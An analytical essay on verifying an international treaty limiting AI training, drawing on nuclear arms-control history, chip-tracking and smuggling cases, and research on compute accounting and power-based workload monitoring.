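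In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that tolerance for error has to shrink as arsenals do. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter if each side has 5,000, but they matter a great deal if each has 50. SIPRI objected that arsenals had grown since 1961 while demands for verification had become stricter, so suspicion seemed to rise with the number of weapons. That is a good objection to using Wiesner's model to forecast what governments will demand, but it doesn't refute his point about what a cheat could achieve, which is what matters for an AI treaty with a low limit. Ten thousand hidden chips would add little to a country that openly trains models on a million, but they could support the most advanced project in the world if everyone else had stopped large training runs.

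### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over tolerance concerned a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. It had insisted on 12 to 20 inspections a year. Kennedy then wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the American negotiator had come down to between eight and ten, and that the Soviet offer of two or three was not an equivalent concession. After the two governments released their letters on 20 January 1963, an American official called the Soviet offer inadequate but hopeful, according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Bends on Nuclear Inspections*. The United States came down to seven, and the Soviet Union offered three.

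Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose tremors at random. Three inspections have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven have a 55% chance. Seven is clearly better, but no calculation can show that a 55% chance is enough and a 28% chance is not.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the same point about the real numbers, which reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept. Supporters and opponents of the ban could both cite real science. For example, a state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a state risked if caught.

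The Soviet government also had a reason to keep the number low, because inspectors looking for tests could look at other things too. Americans were not necessarily more willing to receive inspectors. SIPRI quotes William Colby, a former head of the CIA, who doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works".

The talks on a complete ban failed over this and other differences. Later in 1963, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, and both superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years. Refusing an imperfect check therefore left them with no limit on the number of underground tests.

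Daley expects similar arguments over a limit on AI training, and thinks they could reinforce one another. When a state restricts access because it fears spying, its rival becomes less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying. AI could speed up this cycle, because software that is better at spotting banned training is also better at extracting secrets from the same data. Daley suggests that experts from both sides agree in advance on which evasions to test for and publish how uncertain the results are. This would make it harder to keep inventing new technical objections, though it would not settle how much risk to accept.

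### Scoring how closely treaties inspect

Treaties on high-risk weapons tend to have more thorough inspections, but there are many exceptions, which suggests that danger alone does not determine how much error a treaty can tolerate. In *Trust but Quantify*, which followed a research event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. These include how many kinds of check an agreement has, how deep inspectors' access goes, and whether inspections happen automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. The table also shows what later happened to some of the agreements.

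| Agreement | Score | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.7 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.8 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 53.7 | United States left in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | United States left in 2018 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | Still in force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | Still in force |
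| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.8 | Still in force |

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each had the power and incentive to demand thorough checks of the other. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation, since only Iran's nuclear programme faced inspections. The scores also depend on the weights the researchers chose, and they measure how much checking a treaty allows rather than how many cheats it catches.

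These treaties ended despite thorough inspection. New START lapsed mainly because of Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, so detection helped to end that agreement.

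Wan and colleagues expect an AI treaty to rely mostly on reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events, because deep access to models and training data would be much harder to negotiate. Such a treaty would rank well below START I on their scale, although the danger might be as great.

### When cheating pays

Verification can also prevent violations by making them a bad bet. In the simplest model, a state has no reason to cheat if

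chance of detection × penalty > gain

If a violation brings a gain of 10 and carries a penalty of 25 in the same unit, a 30% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 7.5. That is less than the gain, so a violator can expect to benefit from cheating. Raising the chance of detection to 66% makes the expected penalty 16.5, which is more than the gain.

This version assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even if inspectors find out. If they find out early enough to stop the project, the state gains only when they miss it, and the condition becomes

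chance of detection × penalty > chance of escape × gain

At a 30% chance of detection, the left side is still 7.5, but the right side is now 0.7 × 10 = 7. Early detection can therefore deter a state that late detection would not.

Suppose a lasting lead in AI is worth 1,000 on the same scale. Even certain detection fails to deter if it comes too late to prevent that lead, because the state gives up 25 to gain 1,000. If detection comes in time, its probability must still be about 98% to deter the state. No inspectorate in the contests described so far could promise that rate against a state.

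Larger penalties would help, but Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes. Russia's mild punishment for its doping programme fits that judgement. The penalty may also shrink as the gain grows, because a state with a decisive lead in AI could ignore sanctions that would hurt other states. The IAEA describes deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify, and governments have to guess all three numbers in the formula. They can also misjudge each other. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that a state has a reason to cheat first if it thinks its rival is likely to get away with cheating.

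### Whether AI leaves any margin

SIPRI concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that only one standard could keep verification workable, namely catching militarily significant violations in time to respond. Someone who applies this to AI can argue that a secret run slightly above the limit would give a state a small lead, which others could cancel by resuming their own training. Inspectors could then ignore a few stray chips and concentrate on large clusters. Baker's review of nuclear treaties gives this view some support. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, though weaker earlier ones did. (An undiscovered failure would not be on the record.)

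Daley doubts that AI offers the same margin for error. Some nuclear treaties work partly because each side could still destroy the other even if its rival hid a few extra missiles. A state that gained a permanent monopoly on the most powerful AI might face no such restraint. Late detection would also help little, since the state could already have copied the model. The margin shrinks as algorithms improve, because smaller training runs can then produce equally capable models.

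If leads in AI are short, both sides can benefit from a modest treaty under which they declare large runs in advance and allow monitoring of them, but if leads are permanent, the state that expects to win has little reason to sign. Daley leaves open whether leads last.

Panda and McKeon warn against settling the uncertainty by assuming the worst, though they accept that governments can't entirely dismiss the worst case when the stakes are high. If governments assume the worst, there is a danger that no inspection result can reassure them. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was in fact well ahead. SIPRI cites an account in which John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor treated the lack of evidence for a large Soviet deployment as a sign that one was imminent.

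Without a treaty, every state can train whatever it likes, so a treaty that would catch only two in three serious violations could still be an improvement, though it would seem reckless to someone planning for the worst. If a violation went unnoticed, the treaty could be worse than open competition, because complying states would have stopped building the systems they needed to catch up.

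## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A state that trains a banned model in secret needs chips, a building, electricity, money and staff, and inspectors can look for any of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describe tracking the chips as more reliable than searching for the building.

### Following chips from the factory

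Advanced AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could count nearly every new one. The simplest scheme needs no new technology:

1. Inspectors at the factory record an identifier for each chip.
2. A registry lists who owns the chip and which data centre houses it, and owners report every sale.
3. Inspectors visit the data centres and check a random sample of chips against the registry.
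4. Cameras watch the chips between visits.
5. When a chip wears out, the owner shows inspectors that it has been destroyed.

Inspectors can check a small sample if many chips are missing. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 5,000 of them. Inspectors who check 60 at random have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one missing chip. If the state has moved only 100, they have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling works only if the state can't forge the chips' identifiers, and it doesn't help find chips the state never declared.

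Chips could also report their location by answering signed messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would show that the chip is within 300 km of the server. But anyone who extracts the secret key a chip uses to sign its answers can send them from another machine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect their keys from a capable state, and in 2024 they expected better chips to take at least two years.

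The biggest gap is the chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. If there were four million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 40,000 could finish a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day.

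### Searching for the building

Wasil and colleagues describe five methods that a state can use without its rival's permission, along with ways to evade each of them.

| Method | What could reveal a hidden site | How a state could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment and heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Power monitoring | Electricity use that no declared site explains | Put the chips in a power station |
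| Customs records | More chip imports than the declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial records | Large payments for AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Insiders | Reports from staff, contractors or neighbours | Keep the project small and secret |

Governments already run similar checks for other purposes. Under the Blue Lantern programme, for example, American officials check before and after shipment that exported weapons go to the buyer named on the licence.

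The three groups of researchers distrust different methods. Baker and colleagues class satellite images, financial audits and searches of suspicious sites as mere supplements, because a state could defeat them even if inspectors did everything right. Wasil and colleagues don't rank their methods, but they point out that nobody yet knows how well some of those built into chips would work in practice. Scher and Thiergart have least faith in the search for secret data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide have room for more than 10. (The satellite classifier described at the start of the report found none of the data centres below 10 megawatts in its sample.)

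Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images, since the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. Much of this disagreement is about how large the undeclared sites would be. Scher and Thiergart accept that a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they expect a cheating state to use smaller sites.

A detection method may help to expose a state even if the state can evade it. A state that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites would have to confide in one of the few companies that know how to build one. Each precaution tends to cost money and add people who could reveal the secret.

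### Chipmakers compared with spammers' banks

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated than spam payments, most of which went through three banks. But closing a spammer's bank account stops the income from it, whereas chips keep working for years after their maker stops supplying the owner. Cutting off supply therefore limits how fast a hidden stock of chips can grow but does not disable the chips already in it.

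That stock can become more dangerous over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The draft treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, which should slow these gains if states comply.

A large state can also make its own chips, whereas spammers could not set up their own banks. Huawei already designs AI chips that another Chinese company, SMIC, manufactures. A treaty would need inspectors in those factories too, or the state would control the chokepoint, as Russia did with its anti-doping laboratory. A secret factory would be harder to set up, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking such equipment could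 prevent covert production for years. Wasil and colleagues add that the number of machines in a factory limits how many chips it can make.

The companies at a chokepoint also need a reason to stop cheats. Visa could fine the banks that served spammers, but Nvidia earns money from a sale even if the buyer later smuggles the chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department in November 2026 to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling. They had not shown that Nvidia had done so. Staff can also have their own motives. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over the illegal sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers, calling a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure" (China Economic Review's *Nvidia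 employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)).

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smuggling cases are evidence of how well a government can track them. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes a common pattern. A front company buys the chips legally in the United States, the paperwork lists a buyer who never receives them, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China. Prosecutors had charged eleven people in the four cases, and two had pleaded guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that some smugglers also relabelled the goods. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (Department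 of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

At 2025 prices, $974 million buys about 31,000 H100s. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. The prosecutions and the estimate cover different periods and mixtures of chips, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a detection rate. But if the central figure is about right, most smuggled chips have not led to a prosecution, and even a conviction doesn't bring the chips back.

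Chip smuggling could be easier or harder to stop under a treaty than it is now. China never agreed to the American export controls, and buyers there have no duty to report anything. Under a treaty, both governments would have to register chips and let inspectors count them, which would close many of today's smuggling routes. But today's smugglers are mostly private traders, and a state that decided to cheat could give them real customs papers and help from its intelligence service.

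Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries over the internet instead of importing them. Renting abroad is a form of displacement, like the move of card fraud to online shops. A CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)).

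The United States tried to close this route on 19 November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The details are in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary:

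- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units on the rule's scale of chip performance. An H100 counts for about 15,840, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.
- Data centres that are linked to work as one count together.
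- Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because of the risk of smuggling. Qualifying American companies are exempt.

The rule is too new to judge by results. Its threshold is also far too high for the draft treaty, because at the training speed assumed earlier, 750 rented H100s would finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. The requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which gives a customer a reason to rent through an unrelated front company.

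Rented chips have one advantage for inspectors over smuggled ones, which is that the data centre's owner has records of who paid and how many chips they used. Inspectors can therefore ask someone other than the customer, much as an auditor asks a bank. They would still have to find out what the customer computed.

### Training spread over many small sites

A state could also split a banned run among sites that are each too small to register. Scher and Thiergart consider a run that needs 100,000 H100s. If splitting it among 20 sites made it 30% more expensive, a determined state could easily afford the difference.

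The draft treaty sets a much lower limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored site, and it already forbids linking small sites to train a model together. This ban is hard to enforce because the owner of any one site could deny being part of a network. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft, simulates such networks. Because of the results, MIRI added a limit on chips' memory to the definition of a site that must register. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force the evader to use five times as many sites. The estimates extrapolate from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried.

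Doubling the cost would not deter much by itself. Scher and Thiergart think verification should make violations many times more expensive, for example by making a banned run take over 100 times as long. The larger number of sites matters more because it raises the chance that at least one is exposed. If each site independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposure per year, that chance is about 10% a year with 10,000 sites and 39% with 50,000. Inspectors would then have to trace the rest of the network from the exposed site, and the operator could make this harder by disguising its internet traffic.

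A state that spreads its chips across many small sites is like an athlete who microdoses, in that both stay below a detector's threshold. But smaller doses give the athlete a smaller benefit, while a state that combines thousands of small sites can still get the whole model. The state also needs more people to keep the secret. An athlete can act almost alone, but MIRI expects a hidden network to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and considers it impossible to guarantee that none of the technicians would reveal the network.

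### How three hidden weapons programmes came to light

States have hidden programmes of this size before. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, but they saw only the declared buildings. Iraq relied heavily on calutrons, enrichment machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Export controls concentrated on newer enrichment methods.

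When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. Inspectors who entered after Iraq's defeat eventually found more than 20. A defector helped them, and in June they photographed trucks carrying calutrons away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. They still missed a 1990 plan to make a bomb quickly from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. The plan became known in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq handed over a large store of documents.

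Iran began its secret enrichment work in 1985. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, which American intelligence had probably already noticed. Iran later built another plant inside a mountain at Fordow. American, British and French intelligence found it, and the three governments announced it in September 2009, before the plant had enriched any uranium.

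The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon expanded its weapons work, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention did not provide for inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

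| Hidden activity | Approximate start | Exposed | Years hidden | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspectors after a lost war, and a defector |
| Iranian enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Opposition group |
| Fordow plant | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Foreign intelligence |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | Defector |

Outsiders found the Natanz and Fordow plants within about three years, while they were still under construction, but the wider programmes stayed hidden for much longer. These cases support looking for construction, but a data centre that takes two years to build and a few months to train a model could finish the training in less than three years, before outsiders found it.

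The Soviet case also casts doubt on the idea that big secrets soon leak. By common estimates, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. If the average was 30,000, one senior defector in 16 years works out to one per 480,000 years of work. At that rate, a hidden data centre with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.4% chance of a senior defection like Pasechnik's in two years. A single case can't establish a rate, and Soviet citizens were not free to travel. Still, silence could be likely even if, as MIRI points out, a state can't guarantee it.

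Informants can also raise false alarms. An Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, told intelligence officers that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States presented his story to the UN in February 2003 as part of its case for war, although UN inspectors in Iraq had found no such laboratories. He later admitted that he had made up the story.

### Where the civilian contests mislead

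These cases resemble the civilian contests in several ways. Inspectors in Iraq, like Wirecard's auditor, saw what the party they were checking chose to show them. Iraq's choice of calutrons was a form of displacement, like using older chips to avoid controls on new ones. Insiders were important in exposing large organisations in both settings.

However, the civilian cases make detection look faster than it would be for a secret AI project. Insiders exposed Russia's doping scheme on television after about three years, while the Iraqi, Iranian and Soviet weapons programmes lasted between 9 and 17 years. Russian athletes had to compete abroad and submit to foreign testers, and Wirecard had to publish accounts. A secret weapons programme can operate within its own country and publish nothing, and so can a secret AI project until its owner uses the model.

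The civilian contests also leave out national intelligence, a powerful means of detection. The United States and China would both have spy satellites and foreign intelligence services, which banks and sports federations lack. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But evidence from a rival's spies is harder for other states to check, as the Curveball affair showed.

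Like the civilian record, the record of weapons programmes omits those that stayed secret. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993. Other governments had long suspected a weapons programme, but no insider had exposed the bombs. If the president had kept quiet, the programme might still be only a suspicion.

### Protecting informants from their own state

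Informants against a state take great risks. After Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear weapons plant in 1986, Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. An anonymous website is little help to someone whose computer and home the state may be watching. Baker and colleagues propose that a treaty make private contact with inspectors routine:

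1. The state regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors secure.
2. Every visit lasts equally long, so the state can't tell who reported something.
3. Inspectors show each employee the parts of the state's declaration that concern their own work and ask whether they are accurate. An employee may spot a lie without knowing about the violation behind it.
4. Both sides agree in advance what employees may disclose, so that the visits don't become a way to steal model designs.

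They also suggest rewards and asylum. Large rewards have led informants in business to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who shared $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. To discourage fabrications like Curveball's, inspectors could pay only for reports they have confirmed independently.

The weakness is that the state decides whom to send. Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could use publications and social media to work out who should be coming, and that an impostor could report the deception. People at a hidden site would not appear, but their absence might be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of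 people can do frontier AI research, few enough for inspectors to notice if many of them disappeared from view.

A state can still choose loyal staff and tell each of them little. AI may make that easier by doing more of the research. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with contributing to its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues expect such numbers to fall as AI takes over engineering work. The state would then need fewer people who understand what it is training, though builders, maintenance workers and suppliers would still know the site exists.

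## Checking what declared data centres compute

Inspectors can enter a declared data centre, count its chips and attach instruments to them. But an H100 chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a banned model or running a chatbot for customers. A cheating state may also prefer a declared site because it already has power, cooling and a legitimate purpose.

### Counting chips and accounting for their work

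Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, describe ways to check such a site that overlap heavily with those in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Combined and simplified, they work like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips and compare their identifiers with the registry.
2. Devices on the site's data cables compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passes through. They send only the hashes to the inspectorate, and the state keeps the data.
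3. The state declares what the chips did. Inspectors pick some of these jobs at random, and the state sends the code and data for them to a separate facility that both sides trust. Computers there check the data against the hashes, run the jobs again and compare the results.
4. Inspectors add up the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

Changing a single character of the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. A state that sends the hash therefore commits itself to one version of the data without revealing it. If the Moscow anti-doping laboratory had sent WADA a hash of its database every day, the later edits would have been obvious. Hashes would not have exposed false negatives that staff had entered from the start, so inspectors also need to rerun jobs.

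The calculation for missing chips also works for false records. If a share *p* of records is false and inspectors check *k*, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a state that falsifies 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. Hiding a banned run would usually require falsifying a larger share. At the training speed assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, so a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 0.8% of that. If each record covers the same amount of work, about 380 checks a year, or roughly one a day, would have a 95% chance of picking a false record.

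The state could avoid false records by leaving the banned run out of its declaration and claiming that the chips were idle or slow. Inspectors look for this in the last step, known as compute accounting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the basic formula:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If inspectors can confirm 95% of that, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP remain unexplained, and two months of this would be just enough for a run at the limit. Harack and colleagues point out that chips are finite, so each job that inspectors confirm leaves less capacity for secret ones. Utilisation is the hardest number to check. A state that reports 30% when the true figure is 40% hides a quarter of the site's work.

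### Measurements the operator can't edit

Chips report their own power use and activity, but the operator controls the software that passes the readings on. Gargiulo and Kulp warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones. An inspectorate that accepted them would repeat the mistake of Wirecard's auditor, which relied on screenshots from the company and its trustee. A cloud provider's billing records have the same weakness if the state controls the provider.

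Inspectors could instead install their own power meters. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how tight this limit is on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy needed per operation varied widely with choices by the operator that a meter can't detect. The table shows how much hidden work inspectors could not rule out in the worst case, as a share of what the chip could have done in its declared number format.

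| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Total power use and the declared number format | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was never cold and unused | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. These figures are upper bounds, but in one experiment researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. A power meter alone is therefore a poor basis for compute accounting. Rerunning the declared work helps only if inspectors also know the chip's clock speed; otherwise the bound stays at about 100%. No method of observing clock speed is ready for use. The last two rows rest on assumptions about the cheat that inspectors could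 not check.

Even 5.9% of a big site's computing power would be a lot. If the same share could be hidden at a site with 10,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, it would equal 590 chips, enough to finish a run at the limit in seven weeks.

The state also can't be allowed to choose the trusted facility alone, the way Wirecard chose its trustee. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country, where both sides inspect the hardware and nothing goes in or out unless both agree.

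The recording devices are harder, because each side will suspect the other's equipment. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that needs no processor that both sides trust. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can check what the other's equipment is doing. They have not built it, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The alternative is to build the checks into the chips. Harack and colleagues doubt that this would be quick or easy, since nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

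The gateway monitors only the links between the site and the outside world. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but it can't stop the work itself. It also works only if the results have no other way out. At Sochi, foreign experts watched the laboratory while staff passed bottles through a hole in the wall.

### Checks that a state can practise against

A state would own the same chips as the inspectors and would have helped to negotiate the procedure, so it could build its own copy of the whole inspection system. That would give it better access for testing than criminals could buy from AVCheck. A check is therefore most useful if it works even when the state knows everything about it in advance.

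Random sampling meets this standard. A state that knows inspectors will check 380 jobs still doesn't know which 380. But neither side can be allowed to pick the random numbers alone. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol for other random choices in their gateway, and it would work here too. Each side picks a number and commits to it, for example by sending its hash, so that it can't change the number after seeing the other side's. Both sides then reveal their numbers and combine them. Hashes also meet the standard, because the methods for computing them are already public and don't depend on secrecy.

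Rerunning jobs also mostly works against a state that tries to cheat. But chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so inspectors have to accept small mismatches, and a state could hide information in those mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would prevent this. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released some, reportedly with little loss of speed.

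Classifiers that predict the type of work from power use or network traffic are much more vulnerable. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current drawn by a single H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. Their classifier was 97% accurate at distinguishing training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned from the other three. Three of the disguises were detected at least 99% of the time, and the fourth 48–88%. An extra rule aimed at the fourth raised its detection rate to at least 98%.

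Unlike an antivirus company, an inspectorate would rarely receive the samples it needs to write such rules. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite an earlier classifier, by Rahman and Tajdari, that caught only 43% of training when the evaders knew how it worked. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%, a delay that a state could accept if it was not in a hurry.

Classifiers can also mistake honest work for training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new recordings. The one trained on disguised workloads flagged every sample of one ordinary kind of inference as training. The other flagged few of these samples but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Slower, coarser power measurements reveal even less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power monitoring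 alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

### A biological passport for chips

Kimpson also tested a method that works like the Athlete Biological Passport. The monitor learns what one chip's declared work looks like and flags anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of an H200's electrical current and gave the monitor no examples of training. The monitor still flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In another test, it detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden in ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

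Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test was too short to establish the rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, which may be an innocent mistake. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the power use of an entire data centre, but so far only in simulations.

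Like the passport, this method can fail if the cheating began before the baseline. When Kimpson mixed some training into the baseline recordings, the monitor stopped detecting hidden training. It also raised no alarms during declared work, so nothing showed that it was broken.

Inspectors have remedies that anti-doping agencies lack. They can supervise the baseline recording to ensure that no training takes place during it. They can also run some training themselves later to test whether the monitor detects it, whereas WADA can't inject an athlete with EPO to test its biological passport. Kimpson adds that this trial run has to resemble disguised training, because a damaged monitor may still catch undisguised training. The baseline should also cover several days, because in a rougher test, a monitor using a baseline from a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

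Kimpson used one chip and one small model, and the disguises were not designed to fool this monitor. A state with its own H200s could spend months designing disguises to fool it.

### What else inspectors would learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the access that reveals cheating also reveals secrets. Inspectors who count missiles at a base also learn how to attack it. The access that the other side needs to trust the agreement makes the host easier to defeat. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies both sides, and often none does.

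Harack and colleagues give two examples of fears about secrecy limiting inspections. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use this against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections partly because inspectors might learn biotechnology companies' trade secrets. At an AI data centre, the secrets would include the models, the training methods and perhaps the models' military uses. Even a list of chip locations could help an enemy choose targets. The problem is smaller if foreign spies already know what the inspectors would see.

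Existing research supports Daley's argument that better AI analysis makes this conflict worse. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have mostly studied chips' physical signals as a way to attack the chips. Such signals have revealed the design of AI models and even their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A sensor that can detect training may therefore also help someone copy the model.

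Stored recordings add to the risk because, like athletes' stored urine samples, they can be analysed again with better methods. A state could fear that a future AI system will find secrets in recordings that look harmless today.

### Revealing only a yes or no

One reply is to let nobody see the data. In the design by Harack and colleagues, the state sends its encrypted code and data to the neutral facility, and the inspectorate sends its encrypted tests. The facility uses confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips that hides data even from the people running the machine. The facility checks the data against the earlier hashes, runs the tests, releases only the verdict and deletes the rest.

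If software can't settle a question, human assessors could examine the material inside the facility and report only a yes or no. Because they can't delete what they have seen, they might have to live in isolation for years in the most sensitive cases. Harack and colleagues consider that unworkable in most situations.

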